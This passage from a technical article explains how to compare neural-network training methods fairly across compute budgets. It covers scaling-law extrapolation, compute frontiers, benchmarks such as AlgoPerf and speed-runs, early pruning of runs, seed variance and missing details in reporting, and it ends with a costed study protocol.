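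Xiao fitted a power law with a floor to five models of each design, trained with up to 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The fitted curves crossed at 4 to 5 × 10²¹ operations, more than ten times the compute at which the real crossover occurred, so the extrapolation gave no useful warning. The modified design departed from its fitted curve at less than ten times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Extrapolation can work, since Marin's forecast held over a 300-fold range. Xiao advises testing at larger scales until a crossover appears or the evidence justifies the bet.

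### Building a frontier for each candidate

The jet-tagging study gives the most complete recipe among the sources here for comparing frontiers, and it removes the sources of bias in order:

1. **Make the learning rate independent of model size.** The physicists used an extension of μP that covers depth as well as width. In a test over seven widths and five depths, the best rate stayed the same across widths and drifted slightly with depth, which they corrected with a factor proportional to one over the square root of the depth.
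2. **Tune at one reference size.** They fitted the rules for learning rate and batch size described earlier, separately for each variant.
3. **Choose the shape.** At sizes from about 10 million to 100 million parameters, the best ratio of width to depth grew roughly as the square root of the parameter count.
4. **Train a grid of sizes and budgets.** Each run started with the settings that the rules predicted for it. Some runs shared the same total compute, so that the physicists could find the best size at a fixed budget.
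5. **Extract the frontier in more than one way.** The lower envelope, the fixed-compute comparisons and the three-term fit gave best sizes growing as C^0.52, C^0.55 and C^0.49.

An earlier study of the same kind of network had found C^0.10. *How to scale your HEP ML models* attributes the change to better scaling of the settings and larger datasets, so the exponent of 0.10 probably came from the procedure, not the architecture.

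The pilot also has to be large enough. Even the smallest network, with about 10,000 parameters, kept improving steeply until it had seen a few hundred million jets. A dataset of that size can trace the frontier only up to about 10¹⁷ operations, where model size has barely begun to affect the loss. Below that point, the loss depends mostly on the amount of data. A study confined to that range couldn't show which design scales better.

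Computing the frontiers can show that a simple comparison would have been enough. When the physicists gave the network more kinds of detector measurement, each addition lowered the frontier. The frontiers were nearly parallel, except for the one for the input with the least information, so a comparison at almost any budget would have ranked the other inputs correctly.

### Benchmarks with a fixed budget or a fixed target

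Public benchmarks of training methods usually fix either the budget or the loss. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) fixed the budget in *No Train No Gain*. They tested methods said to speed up the training of BERT and T5, two older language models, by changing the architecture during training, choosing more useful data or using newer optimisers. The gains vanished against a baseline whose learning rate decayed fully within the time allowed. To compare runs on different machines, the researchers converted all times to their equivalents on one reference machine.

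A fixed budget suits a developer who knows how large a training run can be, and matching the learning-rate decay to that budget makes the comparison fair to the baseline. The result applies only to budgets similar to those tested.

AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, sets a target score for each of eight tasks, including translation and speech recognition, and measures how long each training algorithm takes to reach it on identical hardware. One track allows a limited amount of tuning beforehand. In the other, any tuning counts towards the measured time. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyses the first competition, in which a version of the optimiser Shampoo won the track with prior tuning and a schedule-free version of AdamW won the other.

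These rules are good at exposing methods that need heavy tuning or work on only one task. They give little evidence about scaling, because each task has a fixed model and target.

Speed-run contests use a single target. In the best-known one, started by Keller Jordan in 2024, entrants train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 on eight GPUs as fast as they can. The record fell from 45 minutes to under three by 2025. The contest made the optimiser Muon popular, and later studies tested Muon across scales. Chen and colleagues cite two that found about 40 per cent better compute efficiency than AdamW when the settings were scaled correctly. The contest itself measures training speed only at one loss that small models can reach.

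The choice of target can change which of A and B needs less compute. In the crossover example, A needs 1.28 times as much compute as B to reach an excess loss of 1.5, but B needs 1.10 times as much as A to reach 1.1. The schedule also affects the measured time to a target. A run planned for ten hours may reach the target only in its last half hour, when the learning rate falls, even though a run planned for eight hours would also have reached it. A fair time to a target is therefore the length of the shortest planned run that finishes at or below it, which takes several attempts to find.

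### Stopping weak runs early

Most of the compute in a scaling study goes to runs that never touch the frontier. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* tries to save it with successive halving, a procedure that gives every model a little compute, keeps the better half, and repeats with more compute for each survivor. In round r, each surviving model receives

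C_r = B / (M_r × R)

where B is the total budget, M_r is the number of models left and R is the number of rounds. With eight models and three rounds, each model first gets 1/24 of the budget. The best four then get 1/12 more, and the best two of those get another 1/6. The two finalists end up with 29 per cent of the budget each, compared with 12.5 per cent if all eight had shared it equally.

Plain successive halving favours small models because their loss falls sooner and then levels off, so it can discard a large model that would have reached a lower final loss. To reduce this risk, the paper adds a statistical model that predicts how each loss curve will continue, and the method keeps the runs with the best predicted losses. On real training runs of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, this lowered the best final loss by 2.2 to 2.8 per cent on average compared with plain halving.

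The largest saving, 98.7 per cent of the compute needed to train all the models fully, came from sharing 10¹⁹ operations among 20 models. The scaling law fitted to these partial runs was close to the one from full training, but the comparison extended to 10²⁰ operations, ten times the whole budget, so part of the agreement rested on extrapolation. The best loss was 0.59 to 0.67 higher than full training would have given, and the gap was still 0.36 to 0.39 with ten times the budget. The method can recover the rough shape of a scaling law, but these gaps are far too large for choosing between close candidates.

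The length of a run depends on how many rounds it survives, so researchers cannot match a cosine schedule to it in advance. Training at a constant learning rate and decaying it at the end avoids this, but early decisions about which runs to continue then rely on losses measured before the decay. In the eleven ArchSpace runs described earlier, the decay lowered the loss by 0.09 to 0.18. These reductions differ by up to 0.09, so on that evidence a run that trails by less than about 0.09 before the decay could still win.

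Forecasting each run's final loss might make it possible to choose between runs with closer losses. In tests by Bu and colleagues, the formula for the whole loss curve had an average error of 0.16 per cent on a larger model of the same family, or about 0.004 nats at a loss of 2.5. Without the formula's two fitted offsets, the error rose to 1.06 per cent, or 0.027 nats. Each run's peak learning rate and weight decay also have to be proportional to one over the square root of the number of steps. Forecasts this accurate could support pruning among sizes of one design, though not necessarily between designs.

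### What papers leave out

A reader can judge a comparison only if the paper describes it. Li and colleagues counted what 51 scaling papers reported:

| Information in the paper | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A quantified scaling law | 45 |
| The training set-up | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| How the authors fitted the curve | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Loss values or checkpoints | 17 |

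Two thirds of the papers gave readers no data for repeating the fit. Only 13 trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters, and most didn't meaningfully test their fitted law.

Li and colleagues propose a four-part checklist. The first part covers the formula and its variables. The second covers the models, the data, how the researchers count parameters and compute, and whether the training settings change with scale. The third covers which checkpoints they include in the fit and whether they alter the losses, for example by smoothing them. The fourth covers how they fit the curve, which points they drop and how they test the result.

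Their own refits show why such details matter. When they simulated a study that used one learning rate for all model sizes, the fitted law changed greatly with the rate they chose. One of these untuned fits had the lowest fitting error, so a close fit doesn't prove that the learning rate was well tuned. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted optimum at large budgets was below 18, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. The starting values given to the fitting program could also change the result.

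The checklist is incomplete for comparing candidates because it has no questions about how much tuning the baseline received compared with the new design, or how many random seeds the researchers used.

A seed sets a run's random starting weights and often the order of its data. If the losses of runs that differ only in seed have a standard deviation σ, the difference between two candidates with n runs each has a standard error of σ√(2/n). With σ = 0.005 and one run each, the standard error is 0.007. In the crossover example, A and B differ by 0.0066 at 100 times the pilot, so a single pair of runs could easily rank them in the wrong order. Five runs of each would reduce the standard error to 0.003.

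The more ideas a team tests, the more likely one is to look better by chance. Suppose a team tries ten variants that have no effect, with one run each, and reports the best. As with the best of ten checkpoints, the winner's loss will be about 1.5σ, or 0.008, lower on average. At an excess loss of 1.26 that falls as C^(−0.1), this looks like a compute multiplier of 1.06. Rerunning the winner and the baseline with fresh seeds and comparing the new runs removes the bias.

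Some groups already repeat runs. Xiao used five seeds to compare batch sizes on a 19-million-parameter model. The speed-run rules require enough runs to show at the 1 per cent significance level that the average loss meets the target. Teams can rarely afford to repeat their largest runs, so they usually have to measure the noise on small models and assume that it is similar on large ones.

### A short protocol

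The costs in this table refer to an invented study with three compute budgets of 1, 10 and 100 units.

| Step | Error it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| State the target budget and the scarce resource, and report a second axis | A winner that depends on an unstated choice of axis | A few timed steps for each model |
| Tune every candidate, including the baseline, at the two smaller budgets | A gain that comes from a poorly tuned rival | 44 units for five learning rates at one model size |
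| End every schedule at its budget, with the same final learning rate | Comparing a finished run with a snapshot | A separate run or a short branched decay for each budget |
| Train three model sizes at each of the three budgets | A missed crossover, or a frontier through the wrong sizes | 333 units |
| Add two seeds for the best size at the smaller budgets | A ranking decided by chance | 22 units |
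| Forecast the largest runs before training them | A law that fits old runs but predicts new ones badly | None, as the runs are already planned |
| Publish every loss and setting, including dropped runs | A result that nobody can check | Staff time |

The more careful study uses about 400 units of compute for each candidate, or 800 for two, compared with 200 for a single run of each at the largest budget. Cutting the 100-unit runs would save three quarters of the study's compute, but it would also make the crossover estimate less precise. In the crossover example, measuring the exponents over a 100-fold range instead of a tenfold one narrows the estimated crossover from between 60 and 930 times the pilot to between about 90 and 400 times.
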